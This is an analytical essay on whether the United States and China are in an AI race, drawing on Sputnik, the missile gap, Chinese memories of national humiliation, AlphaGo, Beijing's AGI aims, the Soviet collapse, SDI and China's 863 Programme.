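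Officials have kept using the language of a race in 2026, and some have begun to draw conclusions about safety from it. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon and announced an "AI acceleration strategy" in January, has argued that because military AI will be a race, "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't reliably do what people intend. In May Trump postponed an order on voluntary government review of new models, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and on 2 June he signed a weaker version. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if the United States doesn't win in AI, "it's game over". The White House's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, has the headline "America is in a race for Super Intelligence". The administration has used "super intelligence"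 as its name for all AI since September.

Commentators also still draw comparisons to Sputnik. In July, Siskind's *China's Sputnik moment* (2026) described today's equivalent of the satellite as "an AI model trained in China". Chinese state media object to the comparison. In a Xinhua column, *Beyond the "Sputnik Moment" mindset*, Shao (2026) sees "a deeper zero-sum mindset" in it, and People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) attributes it to analysts "confined by Cold War mentality". Both outlets speak for a government that would gain if Washington relaxed, and Xinhua had earlier celebrated R1 for putting China in the lead.

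### Who sold the race

AI companies have promoted the idea of a race with China for years, often to seek government funding or oppose regulation, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors.

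The campaign grew as regulation came closer. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI's comments on the planned AI strategy mentioned China more than thirty times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. In 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that argues AI rules would help China gain supremacy. The fund has raised more than $125 million, according to Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*.

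A company that profits from a warning may still be right, and Transformer acknowledges that some people who talk of a race are sincere. Some critics of the race narrative also accept that it rests partly on genuine security concerns, according to He and Heeks. The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed think tanks that influenced the Biden administration's chip controls, and Nvidia, which calls those controls misguided, wants to sell chips to China.

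In the missile gap debate, the Air Force's interest in more missiles was a good reason to look for evidence from elsewhere, but it took photographs to refute its estimate. Similarly, the lobbying record shows why race claims are so common in Washington, but not whether China is racing.

Anthropic cites the AI race as a reason for tighter controls on chips, so that America and its allies can "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Nvidia cites the same race as a reason to sell chips abroad, so that the world runs on American technology. Because the idea of a race can support both policies, it does not settle which one to choose.

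The direct evidence on whether China is racing to build AGI is mixed. Beijing's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a state-led race would probably require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Official silence is also weak evidence that China is not racing, because the Soviet Union denied its Moon programme for twenty years. Yet analysts who saw no Soviet missile launch sites were wrong to assume that the sites were hidden.

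### Where the comparison breaks down

People have been asking where the AI race would end since at least 2019, when Pascal and Hwang (2019) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* that it was far from clear what "winning" in AI would be. Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), develop this argument in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. The space race had a clear end point, a flag on the Moon, whereas military AI is a steady accumulation of capabilities. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win for good only by using its lead to conquer its rival, wreck its research or threaten it into submission, and that if officials mean this, they should present it openly to the public.

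Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, sees several AI races rather than the single one in the action plan. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he distinguishes competition over the most advanced models from competition over computing power, global technical standards, and the use of AI in robots and factories. American firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent, but Kahl thinks China could still lead in cheap models and AI-powered machines.

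The American government paid for the bomb and for Apollo, owned the results and could stop when it chose, whereas AI is being built by private companies, mostly with investors' money. Ferguson estimates that four of them may spend between 4 and 9 trillion dollars over five years. The companies are also racing one another, as Chan pointed out, and would keep going without China. Even Los Alamos, which had a single employer, kept working after Germany dropped out of the race.

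AI also spreads faster than the bomb did. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. Arbel and Tokson think the release itself did the most to erode OpenAI's lead, because it showed competitors that the method worked, much as the bombing of Hiroshima had shown Soviet physicists that an atomic bomb was possible. Rivals can also train on the answers a leader's models give. Anthropic says it has traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Under these conditions, a leader that moves faster can also speed up its rivals.

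Scholars who use the nuclear comparison accept most of this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI. It finds wide agreement that AI as a whole is not an arms race, because it is a general-purpose technology like electricity, although military uses could become one. AI is also much harder to detect than a uranium plant, which makes a mistake like the missile gap easier to repeat. The engineer Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin's article, warns that a country can quite easily fake progress in AI and provoke its rivals into chasing something that doesn't exist.

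Belief in a race can also produce one. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive investment looks threatening to the other and prompts more investment. Liu and Widder describe a similar loop within one country, where talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions that officials later cite as proof of the race. There is at least anecdotal evidence that the loop also operates between the United States and China. When the American action plan was released during an AI conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that its first line had made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

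### The case for the comparison

The best defence of racing is that people have to judge the decision by what its makers knew at the time. In 1942, the physicists knew that Germany had the scientists, the uranium and a government that would use a bomb. They were wrong about Germany, which cost a great deal of money, but underestimating it might have lost the war. Someone who thinks that advanced AI could be as decisive as the bomb, and who doesn't know what Chinese laboratories are doing, may reasonably accept a large risk of racing against nobody. But an unnecessary race could do more harm this time. If Hegseth's trade-off is wrong and badly controlled AI is itself the danger, then speed adds to the risk whether or not anyone else is racing.

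A temporary lead can also matter, and a few months could be enough if a government were willing to use the advantage. Ferguson, a historian who takes the Cold War parallels seriously, compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that it uncovered a 27-year-old one in a widely respected operating system. The company expected others to match it within six to eighteen months. Ferguson writes that for at least half a year the United States had such a weapon and China did not.

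Some leads do last, as Arbel and Tokson admit. For decades, the West has kept its advantage in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because both depend on factories and skills that nobody can copy from a file. China's lag in chips looks more like these cases than like its lag in models.

The AI race might have a finish line if a system became good enough at AI research to improve itself and its owner's lead compounded. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would happen, because returns to effort usually diminish and the process would soon run short of chips and electricity. China generates far more electricity than the United States. Their doubts are based on how AI has improved while people did most of the research, and nobody can yet be sure that the pattern will hold when machines do it. Much of the case for racing depends on whether it will.

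Ferguson, however, uses the comparison to argue for arms control, of the kind that Washington and Moscow reached only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. He writes that a Chinese government that expects the United States to win the race has rational grounds for fear and might act before the gap widens. He thinks its most obvious move would be to take control of the waters around Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips.

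## Chinese memories of falling behind

Chinese pupils learn about a century of wars that their country lost, mostly to enemies with better ships and guns, and about industrial revolutions that happened elsewhere. Officials in Beijing draw on both when they explain why China needs AI.

### The defeats

The First Opium War began in 1839, after a Chinese official destroyed more than 1,000 tonnes of opium that British merchants had brought to sell. Britain sent a fleet that included the *Nemesis*, an iron steamship that could go far up shallow rivers. In 1842 the ruling Qing dynasty gave up Hong Kong and opened five ports to British trade. In 1860 British and French troops entered Beijing and burned the emperor's summer palace. Japan, which Chinese officials had long looked down on, beat China in 1895 and took Taiwan.

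In 1900 soldiers from eight countries occupied Beijing to defeat the Boxers, a movement that had killed foreign missionaries and thousands of Chinese Christians. The winners made China agree to pay them 450 million taels of silver, several times the government's yearly income. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. The war that followed killed at least 14 million Chinese people. In the official account, the century of humiliation ends with the Communist victory of 1949.

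Better weapons explain some of these defeats more fully than others. In 1894 China owned two German-built battleships larger than any ship in the Japanese navy, but it lost the war at sea, partly because its crews were short of good shells and its southern fleets stayed out of the fighting. The deadliest Chinese war of the nineteenth century was a civil war, the Taiping Rebellion, which killed perhaps 20 million people.

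### What the schools teach

The usual summary of the century is the maxim *luohou jiuyao aida*, "the backward get beaten". It closely resembles Stalin's 1931 remark to Soviet factory managers that "those who fall behind get beaten." The Chinese Communist Party has used the maxim to justify its nuclear weapons and crewed space flights, according to *National Humiliation, History Education, and the Politics of Historical Memory* (Wang, 2008).

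Under Mao Zedong, Communist historians explained the defeats differently from the maxim. They mainly blamed corrupt rulers, meaning the Qing court and later the Nationalist Party, and treated foreign invasion as a secondary cause. Schoolbooks of the time presented the Chinese people as victors. This version of history implied that a weak country needs a revolution, whereas the maxim implies that it needs science and industry. Wang cites a search of the National Library's records that found no new books about national humiliation published between 1947 and 1990.

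The emphasis changed after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests of June 1989. Days later, Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, told army commanders that the party's biggest mistake of the decade had been in education, because it had not told people enough about "what China was like in the old days". In March 1991 the new party leader, Jiang Zemin, asked the education ministry to teach modern history to everyone from kindergarten to university. The patriotic education campaign began that year and expanded in 1994.

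The state publisher issued new history textbooks in 1992. The old books had described a struggle between classes, but the new ones described the main conflict as one between China and foreign invaders. They even gave the Nationalists considerable credit for fighting Japan. Modern Chinese history became a compulsory 99-hour high-school course, and the university entrance exam began testing science students on it too. In 1995 the government named 100 model sites for patriotic education, of which 40 commemorate conflicts with foreign countries and 24 commemorate the civil war between the Communists and the Nationalists.

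The party's campaign revived an older theme. Fredman writes in *Chinese Exceptionalism* that "Never forget national humiliation" became a popular phrase around 1915, when Japan was demanding wide powers over China. The campaign has outlasted the leaders who began it, and a law on patriotic education took effect in January 2024.

Wang connects the campaign to a change in what young Chinese people protested about. In the 1980s they marched against corruption and dictatorship, and in the 1990s many turned against the West. The timing fits, but that doesn't prove the lessons caused the change, because much else happened in those years, including the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

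### Whether the lessons change minds

Chinese provinces adopted a new set of high-school politics textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010, so students who entered high school a year apart in the same province could have studied different books. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this difference to isolate the textbooks' effect. They surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared neighbouring year groups in provinces that had switched books with the same year groups in provinces that had not.

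The new books changed several political attitudes by 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation, enough to move an average student to between the 54th and 58th percentile. Students who had used them trusted officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had wanted. Their trust in banks, charities and other people did not change, so the books had probably not just made them more trusting in general.

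The government also wanted the books to strengthen national identity, but the effect on identity was too small to distinguish from zero. The study covered politics textbooks, not history textbooks, and all its participants attended one of China's most selective universities. It is good evidence that Chinese schooling can change political opinions, but it shows little about the effects of teaching national humiliation.

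In *The Power of History* (2023), Yiqing Xu and Jiannan Zhao tested the effect of a humiliation narrative in an experiment with 1,890 urban internet users. They gave 470 participants a schoolbook passage that presented the Boxers as heroes resisting cruel foreigners. Each of the others read a balanced account that included the Boxers' violence, a report on the Olympic victory of China's women's volleyball team, or an article on interior design.

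Reading the schoolbook passage raised people's sense of national victimhood by 0.13 standard deviations compared with reading the interior design article. Its readers were also more likely to think that foreign governments were trying to slow China's rise, and more willing to retaliate, particularly in the trade dispute with the United States and over American sanctions on Huawei. Wu's replication shows that, by chance, 19 percent of the passage's readers were party members, compared with 10 to 15 percent in the other groups. Xu and Zhao adjusted for this difference.

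The effect on victimhood was 0.2 standard deviations among people without a college degree, and the researchers found none among graduates. The result for graduates matters more for AI because almost everyone who makes Chinese technology policy has a degree. Graduates may be harder to persuade because they have more sources of information. They may also have absorbed the lesson so thoroughly at school that one more page added nothing. Stanford SCCEI's *How Do Narratives of Historical Victimization in China Shape National Identity* reports that Xu and Zhao suspect long exposure hides part of the effect for everyone.

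Other experiments have tested how humiliation affects decisions about war. In *National Humiliation and International Conflict* (Masterson 2020), 804 American adults wrote about a time they had felt humiliated, a time they had felt ashamed, or their last trip to the grocery store. They then read about an invasion of a small country and said whether the United States should send troops. Some read that sending troops would be "very costly", and others read that it would not.

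Masterson measured people's humiliation after the essay and estimated how much it changed their answers. Humiliation raised support for sending troops only when the war would be very costly, and shame had no such effect. Learning about the high cost lowered support by 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1, and humiliation raised it by 0.076, so humiliated people answered almost as if the cost did not matter.

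In a laboratory version, 196 participants played a two-player game for real money. Each player received six dollars if neither attacked. A successful first strike paid seven dollars in one version of the game and five in the other, where attacking made no financial sense. Participants who had written about being humiliated attacked more often, but only in the five-dollar version, and by a few percentage points at most.

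The participants in both experiments were in the United States, and they wrote about personal humiliations, whereas Chinese pupils learn about national ones. Masterson tried to repeat the work in China but couldn't, because questions about imaginary international crises had become too politically sensitive. His best Chinese evidence comes from more than 1.6 billion posts on the social network Weibo. *Catching Fire* (Masterson 2024) reports that users' posts about national humiliation led their followers to write more about it and about using military force. But followers and the people they follow read the same news, so it is hard to be certain how much of this spreads from one person to another.

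All of this evidence is about public opinion and war. Nobody has tested whether reminding Chinese officials of the Opium War changes what they think about AI.

### Whether leaders mean it

Many China scholars think that the party invokes the memory of national humiliation when it helps and drops it when it doesn't. China's relations with Japan offer strong evidence for this. From the 1950s to the 1970s Beijing avoided quarrels over wartime history because it had more pressing strategic interests, and in 1972 it gave up its claim to war reparations. It began to attack Japanese accounts of the war only in the early 1980s, when doing so helped it at home, according to the political scientist Yinan He in *Remembering and Forgetting the War*. Beijing's present silence about the land that Tsarist Russia took fits this pattern.

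In a dissertation, Masterson argues that parties choose such stories when they bear no blame for the defeat, can link their opponents to it, and want the public to make sacrifices now for the nation. The Communist Party dates from 1921, so it can't be responsible for the Opium Wars, and it has always blamed the Nationalists for part of what followed. A long, expensive campaign to make China's own chips is the kind of policy a government would want to justify this way.

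There is also evidence that China's leaders feel the nationalism they teach. The Journal of Politics blog records that after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Jiang Zemin told a meeting of top leaders he had been so angry that "my mind went completely blank". He may have been performing for his colleagues. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How Emotional Contagion Could Lead to Conflict with China* cites another example from the historian Sulmaan Wasif Khan. In 2000 Premier Zhu Rongji gave an angry speech about Taiwan that damaged China's foreign relations, and Khan blames the speech on "childhood lessons" in nationalism. A leader who was only using nationalism for effect would probably have stopped before it did harm.

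Even a leader who began by using the memory of foreign bullying may not be able to drop it. Citizens who have learned to see foreign governments as bullies can demand a tough response that the leadership would like to avoid. Masterson thinks this pressure matters even in a one-party state, because leaders know that removal from office, though unlikely, could mean prison or death.

Whether Xi Jinping believes the maxim or finds it convenient, he has reason to spend heavily on technology and to tell people why, so both views mostly lead to the same forecast for AI. The forecasts differ if Washington offers Beijing a good bargain. A leader who finds the story convenient can tone it down and accept, as Beijing did with Japan in 1972, while one who believes it is more likely to suspect a trap.

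### The industrial revolutions that China missed

Chinese leaders have a second historical memory, about why China fell behind. In September 2013 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, that China had gone from leading the world to lagging behind it partly because it had missed the great opportunities of earlier scientific and industrial revolutions. The revolutions usually listed are steam power and electricity, which China missed, and computing, which it joined late.

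In June 2014, Xi Jinping told China's senior scientists a story to show that knowledge does not help a country unless it is used. In 1708 the Kangxi emperor had Jesuit missionaries survey his empire, and ten years later they had produced one of the best maps in the world. The court kept it secret, but the missionaries took their material home and published it, so for a long time Europeans knew China's geography better than the Chinese did.

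Historians tell a more complicated story about the missed revolutions. Kenneth Pomeranz has argued that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until around 1800, and that England pulled ahead largely because it had accessible coal and could draw on land in the Americas. From the 1860s, Qing officials built modern arsenals and shipyards, and later bought the two battleships from Germany. Xi puts more weight on rulers' decisions, as one would expect from the head of a party that wants to direct technology.

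In October 2018 Xi applied the lesson to AI, telling the Politburo that the technology would help decide whether China could seize the opportunities of the new technological revolution. The State Council, China's cabinet, had already issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and aimed to build a "first-mover advantage". It called for China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

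The plan also called for the core AI industry to be worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and for the industries that use AI to be worth ten times that. Official figures for the core industry in 2024 were already well above the 2025 target of 400 billion yuan, although officials also decide which companies count.

Someone who reasons from these memories will expect technology to decide which countries give orders and which obey, and will expect the country that leads in AI to use its lead as Britain used its steamships. An American proposal to freeze AI at its present level would look to them like a request that China stay behind. They will also expect any foreign supplier to cut China off eventually. In 2018 Xi told scientists that core technologies cannot be asked for, bought or begged for, and his government's drive for self-reliance in chips follows from that belief.

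If China lost its lead because steam and electricity spread through other countries' factories, then the country that uses AI most widely should gain the most, and whoever invents it first may gain little. China invented gunpowder and printing and still fell behind. This expectation is less obvious to Americans. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to give priority to applications. Four months later the State Council's AI+ Initiative set a target for more than 70 percent of the relevant users to have adopted new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. In a little over a year, the first target will help test whether the state can force a technology to spread, if Beijing explains how it measures adoption.

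### AlphaGo as China's Sputnik

The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's business in China, popularised the idea that AlphaGo gave China its "Sputnik moment". AlphaGo was a Go program from Google's London company DeepMind. The Chinese have played Go, a board game, for more than 2,500 years. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. By Kai-Fu Lee's count, 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, and two months later the State Council issued its AI plan. Two professors who had advised the government told *The New York Times* that the 2016 match had made a deep impression on officials.

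However, Chinese officials had begun working on AI before AlphaGo's matches. The state had funded high technology under the 863 Programme since 1986. In July 2015 the Internet Plus plan listed AI among its priorities, and later that year the Chinese Academy of Engineering began the "AI 2.0" study that laid the groundwork for the 2017 plan. The Obama White House published two reports on AI in October 2016, so Chinese planners had an American strategy to respond to as well as AlphaGo. The public shock was also uneven, because the authorities stopped Chinese websites from showing Ke Jie's match live.

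The United States had announced its own satellite project in 1955, two years before Sputnik, so timing doesn't refute the comparison with Sputnik. Sputnik mattered because Washington then spent much more, so spending is a better test. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a dialogue about whether China is racing to AGI, says the Chinese state's AI "megaproject" amounted to only about 300 million dollars, which officials divided among dozens of small research projects. After Sputnik, Congress voted roughly a billion dollars for education alone, when a dollar bought about ten times as much. Other Chinese bodies promised more. Tianjin announced a fund of 100 billion yuan in 2018, but cities often spend less on such funds than they promise. In 2019 China's education ministry allowed 35 universities to offer degrees in AI, which does resemble the American response of 1958.

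AlphaGo probably moved AI up slightly on officials' existing list of priorities. American restrictions on Huawei and advanced chips are better candidates for a Chinese Sputnik. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that they "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese state, and that the effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry is now "Manhattan Project-like". If so, China started its crash programme much more in response to what Washington had refused to sell than to a spectacular American success.

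### Whether Beijing wants AGI

Chan sees no such programme for AGI. In his testimony he described China as running several races at once, in efficiency, adoption and robots. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, agree in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025). They report that most of Beijing's influential advisers see today's AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also write that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that it was unclear whether the leaders wanted it.

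Spending plans support them. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over 53 billion dollars in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend about 650 billion dollars in 2026 alone. But China's lower spending may reflect what it can afford, and Chan himself attributes its priorities partly to shortages of chips and capital. Nobody knows whether Beijing would keep the same priorities if China had as many chips as the United States.

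Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology agree that China is ahead in putting AI to use, but they think the Chinese state is pursuing AGI at the same time, and by more routes than American companies are. Besides large language models, it funds AI modelled on the brain, systems that connect brains to computers, and "embodied" AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines that learn from the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most likely route to an early form of AGI.

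CSET's William Hannas has made this case in the most detail. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide move towards robots, pursued both for commercial reasons and to reach AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), published earlier that year, reported that top state-funded institutes were exploring alternatives to large models. If this is right, giant data centres are the wrong sign to look for when judging whether China is racing to AGI.

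The problem with this argument is that China would want the same robots even if it had no interest in AGI, because it has a growing labour shortage and more factories than any other country. The German think tank MERICS lists AGI as one possible benefit that policymakers see in embodied AI, after economic growth and military power. Chan, who doubts that Beijing is pursuing AGI, told the committee that embodied AI is a major priority of the new five-year plan and a key target for a national venture fund of 138 billion dollars. He counts this as evidence that China wants to use AI in the physical economy.

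The documents are just as hard to interpret, partly because the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* cites the 2017 plan as early evidence of a serious AGI effort because it includes "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". But the phrase comes at the end of a list of research topics in one of several fields of basic theory, where a national goal would be unlikely to appear.

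The Politburo's statement in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, is stronger evidence. It called for attention to the development of AGI (the Chinese term can also be translated as "general-purpose AI") and to an "innovation ecosystem" around it. The state had also backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which has the same term in its name, since 2020.

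The five-year plan of March 2026 is the most recent official text that bears on whether China is racing to build AGI. The passage quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* lists exploring "pathways" to AGI after items that include AI agents and robots, then calls for developing industry-specific models alongside general ones. The government is interested enough in AGI to include it, but if it had decided to race, it would probably have set a date, as Kennedy did for the Moon and the 2017 plan did for leadership in AI.

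Chinese companies are clearer than Beijing about what they want, and some of them want AGI, as even Chan acknowledges. Beijing's disputed aims affect how much help these companies can expect, but not what their engineers are trying to build. Huawei plans to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, plans to make 500,000. Those chips could train very large models or run inexpensive models for millions of factories and offices, and Beijing has not had to choose publicly between these uses.

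Chinese leaders cannot tell from the memory of missed industrial revolutions which technology will drive the next one. They currently seem to think it is AI in general, so they are spreading AI as widely as they can. Dean Ball, who helped write the American AI action plan, said in December 2025 that Beijing did not strike him as convinced about AGI, and that he was glad. He worried about what would happen if that changed, because a country that starts late has to spend more to catch up and may take dangerous steps. A leader who believes that China lost a century by coming late to steam would have a strong reason to do both.

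## The Soviet collapse: one event, two lessons

The Chinese leaders who regret that their country was late to adopt steam power also remember that the Soviet Union ruined itself trying to keep up with the United States, matching it in nuclear missiles before breaking up. Many Americans count the Soviet collapse as a victory in the arms race, while the Chinese Communist Party treats it as a warning about how a ruling party loses power.

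### Reagan's shield

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced research into weapons that could destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. The research became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars" because some of the weapons would have been lasers in orbit. The U.S. State Department's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) described the program's aim as a future in which a country's safety would not depend on threatening nuclear retaliation, but the United States never built the planned missile defense.

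In the popular American account, Moscow realised that it couldn't afford to compete in missile defence, made concessions and then collapsed. Peter Schweizer's book *Victory* (1994) argues this at length. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports a milder view from SDI's first chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, that the programme played some role in the collapse. The Russian security scholar Genrikh Trofimenko said that 99 percent of Russians credited Reagan's insistence on SDI, though the figure was presumably his impression.

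Most writing on SDI relies on American sources, as Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, by Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, instead draws on Soviet documents and notes kept by Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Soviet leadership on the defence industry until 1990.

At first Moscow started to copy SDI. In July 1985 the government approved two large packages of research, one on ground-based defences and the other on weapons in space. But the defence industry had filled them mostly with existing projects, including the Mir space station, probably to protect its funding. A Soviet commission had already judged that even prototypes of laser weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

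The most advanced of the space projects was Skif, an orbiting laser meant to attack satellites. Its first spacecraft carried no working weapon, and by early 1987 officials had cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests to avoid embarrassing Soviet negotiators. The rocket flew on 15 May 1987, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. Work on the next one had stopped by September.

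Soviet engineers had meanwhile turned to cheaper ways of getting missiles past a shield. They studied engines that burned for less time, missiles that spun so that a laser couldn't heat one spot for long, and a version of their largest missile with eight separate second stages, which would give the defenders eight targets early in the flight. Most of this used technology they already had. They kept the plans in reserve in case arms talks failed, and Podvig thinks having them gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate. In 1987 Moscow stopped insisting on limits to SDI and signed a treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles.

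Podvig finds no evidence that SDI, or the Soviet response to it, substantially increased the burden on the economy. He concludes that SDI slowed arms control and strengthened the Soviet officials who wanted a longer arms race. His documents come mostly from the defence industry, so they may understate how much SDI worried the political leaders. Gorbachev thought it important enough that he withdrew an offer of deep missile cuts at the 1986 Reykjavik summit when Reagan refused to limit the programme.

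### What broke the Soviet Union

A better version of the American argument concerns the whole cost of the arms race. Nobody knows that cost exactly, because Soviet prices were a poor guide to real costs and the published defence budget was false. In 1989 Gorbachev put defence spending at 77 billion roubles, nearly four times the official figure and about 9 percent of national output. The CIA estimated 15 to 17 percent for the 1980s. Gorbachev's memoirs give 20 percent, and some estimates are higher. The United States spent about 6 percent at the height of Reagan's build-up.

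In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of GNP that the Soviet Union spent on defense, from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. It did so because it had learned that Soviet factories were much less efficient at making weapons than its analysts had assumed, not because it had found more weapons.

Even by the lower estimates, military spending was a heavy burden for an economy perhaps half the size of America's. But the Soviet Union had carried that burden for decades, and exhaustion doesn't explain the timing of the collapse very well. Gorbachev began cutting the armed forces in 1989, and the economy fell apart while military spending was going down. North Korea probably spends an even larger share of its output on its military, and its government has survived famine.

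Historians give more weight to how Gorbachev's government managed an economy that was already stagnating. The price of oil, the main Soviet export, roughly halved in 1986. Reforms in 1987 and 1988 let factory managers raise wages without giving them much reason to produce more. The government also covered its growing deficit by printing money, and so, with wages rising too, goods disappeared from the shops. Competitive elections then gave the republics their own leaders, who could refuse Moscow's orders. Vladislav Zubok's *Collapse* (2021) blames these choices above all, and Stephen Kotkin's *Armageddon Averted* argues that the Soviet Union of 1985 was stagnant but stable and could have lasted for years.

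The arms race belongs in this explanation as one reason why Gorbachev wanted reform. It can't explain why the reforms went so badly.

### The lesson Beijing drew

Xi Jinping explains the collapse in terms of belief and discipline. In a January 2013 speech, which the party journal *Qiushi* published in 2019, he said that the Soviet party fell partly because it had repudiated its own history, including Lenin and Stalin. He added that its local branches had almost ceased to function and that it no longer commanded the army. In a leaked speech a few weeks earlier, he had complained that in the end "nobody was a real man" and nobody came out to resist. The leaked speech has never been official, but it closely matches the published one.

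This is the dominant view in the party today. In 2013, officials had to watch a documentary that made much the same argument. Chinese scholars offered many other explanations in the 1990s and 2000s. The American political scientist David Shambaugh catalogued dozens of them in *China's Communist Party* (2008), including an economy distorted by military spending. The idea that the arms race wore the Soviet Union out is common among Chinese scholars and commentators, but it is only one cause among many, and Xi's best-known speeches on the collapse do not dwell on it.

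Historians would accept part of Xi's account. Gorbachev let Soviet citizens read about Stalin's crimes, gave up the party's legal monopoly on power in 1990 and mostly avoided using force. The men who tried to overthrow him in August 1991 sent tanks into Moscow but could not bring themselves to storm the Russian parliament. But Kotkin sees Gorbachev as a sincere socialist who expected reform to make people believe in the system again, which would mean that his ideals damaged the Soviet Union more than a cynical leader would have.

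If the party applies this lesson to AI, it will worry at least as much about how the technology affects its control at home as about who is ahead. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces Chinese leaders' concern with detecting social grievances early to the Soviet collapse and the protests of 1989. China's 2023 rules for chatbots and similar services are consistent with these priorities, since they require output to reflect "core socialist values" even though this makes extra work for companies trying to catch up with American ones.

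The lesson about the arms race that China took from the Soviet collapse may have confirmed a policy it already had. In 1985 Deng Xiaoping began cutting the army by a million soldiers and told his generals to be patient while the economy grew. Chen (2019), in *From Mao to Deng*, argues that for China the Cold War had in many ways ended by the late 1970s, when it sided with Washington and turned to economic reform.

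### The 863 Programme

Deng also had to decide what to do about SDI. In July 1985 Chinese space officials met in Qinhuangdao and discussed possible responses, according to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* (2021). On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists sent him a letter. Although they had worked on China's nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites, they warned that decades of concentrating on weapons had crippled civilian science, according to RealClearWorld's *China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (2009).

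Liu (2019) adds in *863计划*, a magazine history of the programme, that the scientists told Deng that real high technology cannot be bought and that a country that started too late would struggle to recover. Deng approved the idea two days later. The name 863 comes from the year and month, March 1986.

More than 200 scientists spent over half a year deciding what the programme should cover. They chose seven fields, with biotechnology first, followed by space, information technology, advanced defence, automation, energy and new materials. Deng ruled that the work should serve both civilian and military needs, "with the civilian as the main". One of the topics was intelligent computers, so the programme paid for some of China's early work on AI.

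It was also cheap. One of the four, the nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang, thought 200 million yuan a year would be enough. Xinmin Weekly (2019) reports that the leadership gave 10 billion yuan in total, when the government spent about 200 billion a year. Spread over the 15 years the planners expected to need, this was about a third of one percent of the budget, or roughly 200 million dollars a year at the exchange rate of the time. SDI was costing about 3 billion dollars a year.

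SDI was only part of the reason for the programme. Liu mentions it alongside a European research programme and a Japanese one, and *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, by China's Ministry of Science and Technology, leaves it out. The programme was also partly military. RSIS's *China’s [Secret] Civil-Military Megaprojects* (2013) calls it China's most important joint civilian and military research effort since the one that produced its first nuclear weapons and satellite. Although China declined to build a shield, it used the programme to study high-power lasers, the technology at the heart of SDI. The chief scientist of the expert group overseeing the laser work was at one time the weapons physicist Du Xiangwan.

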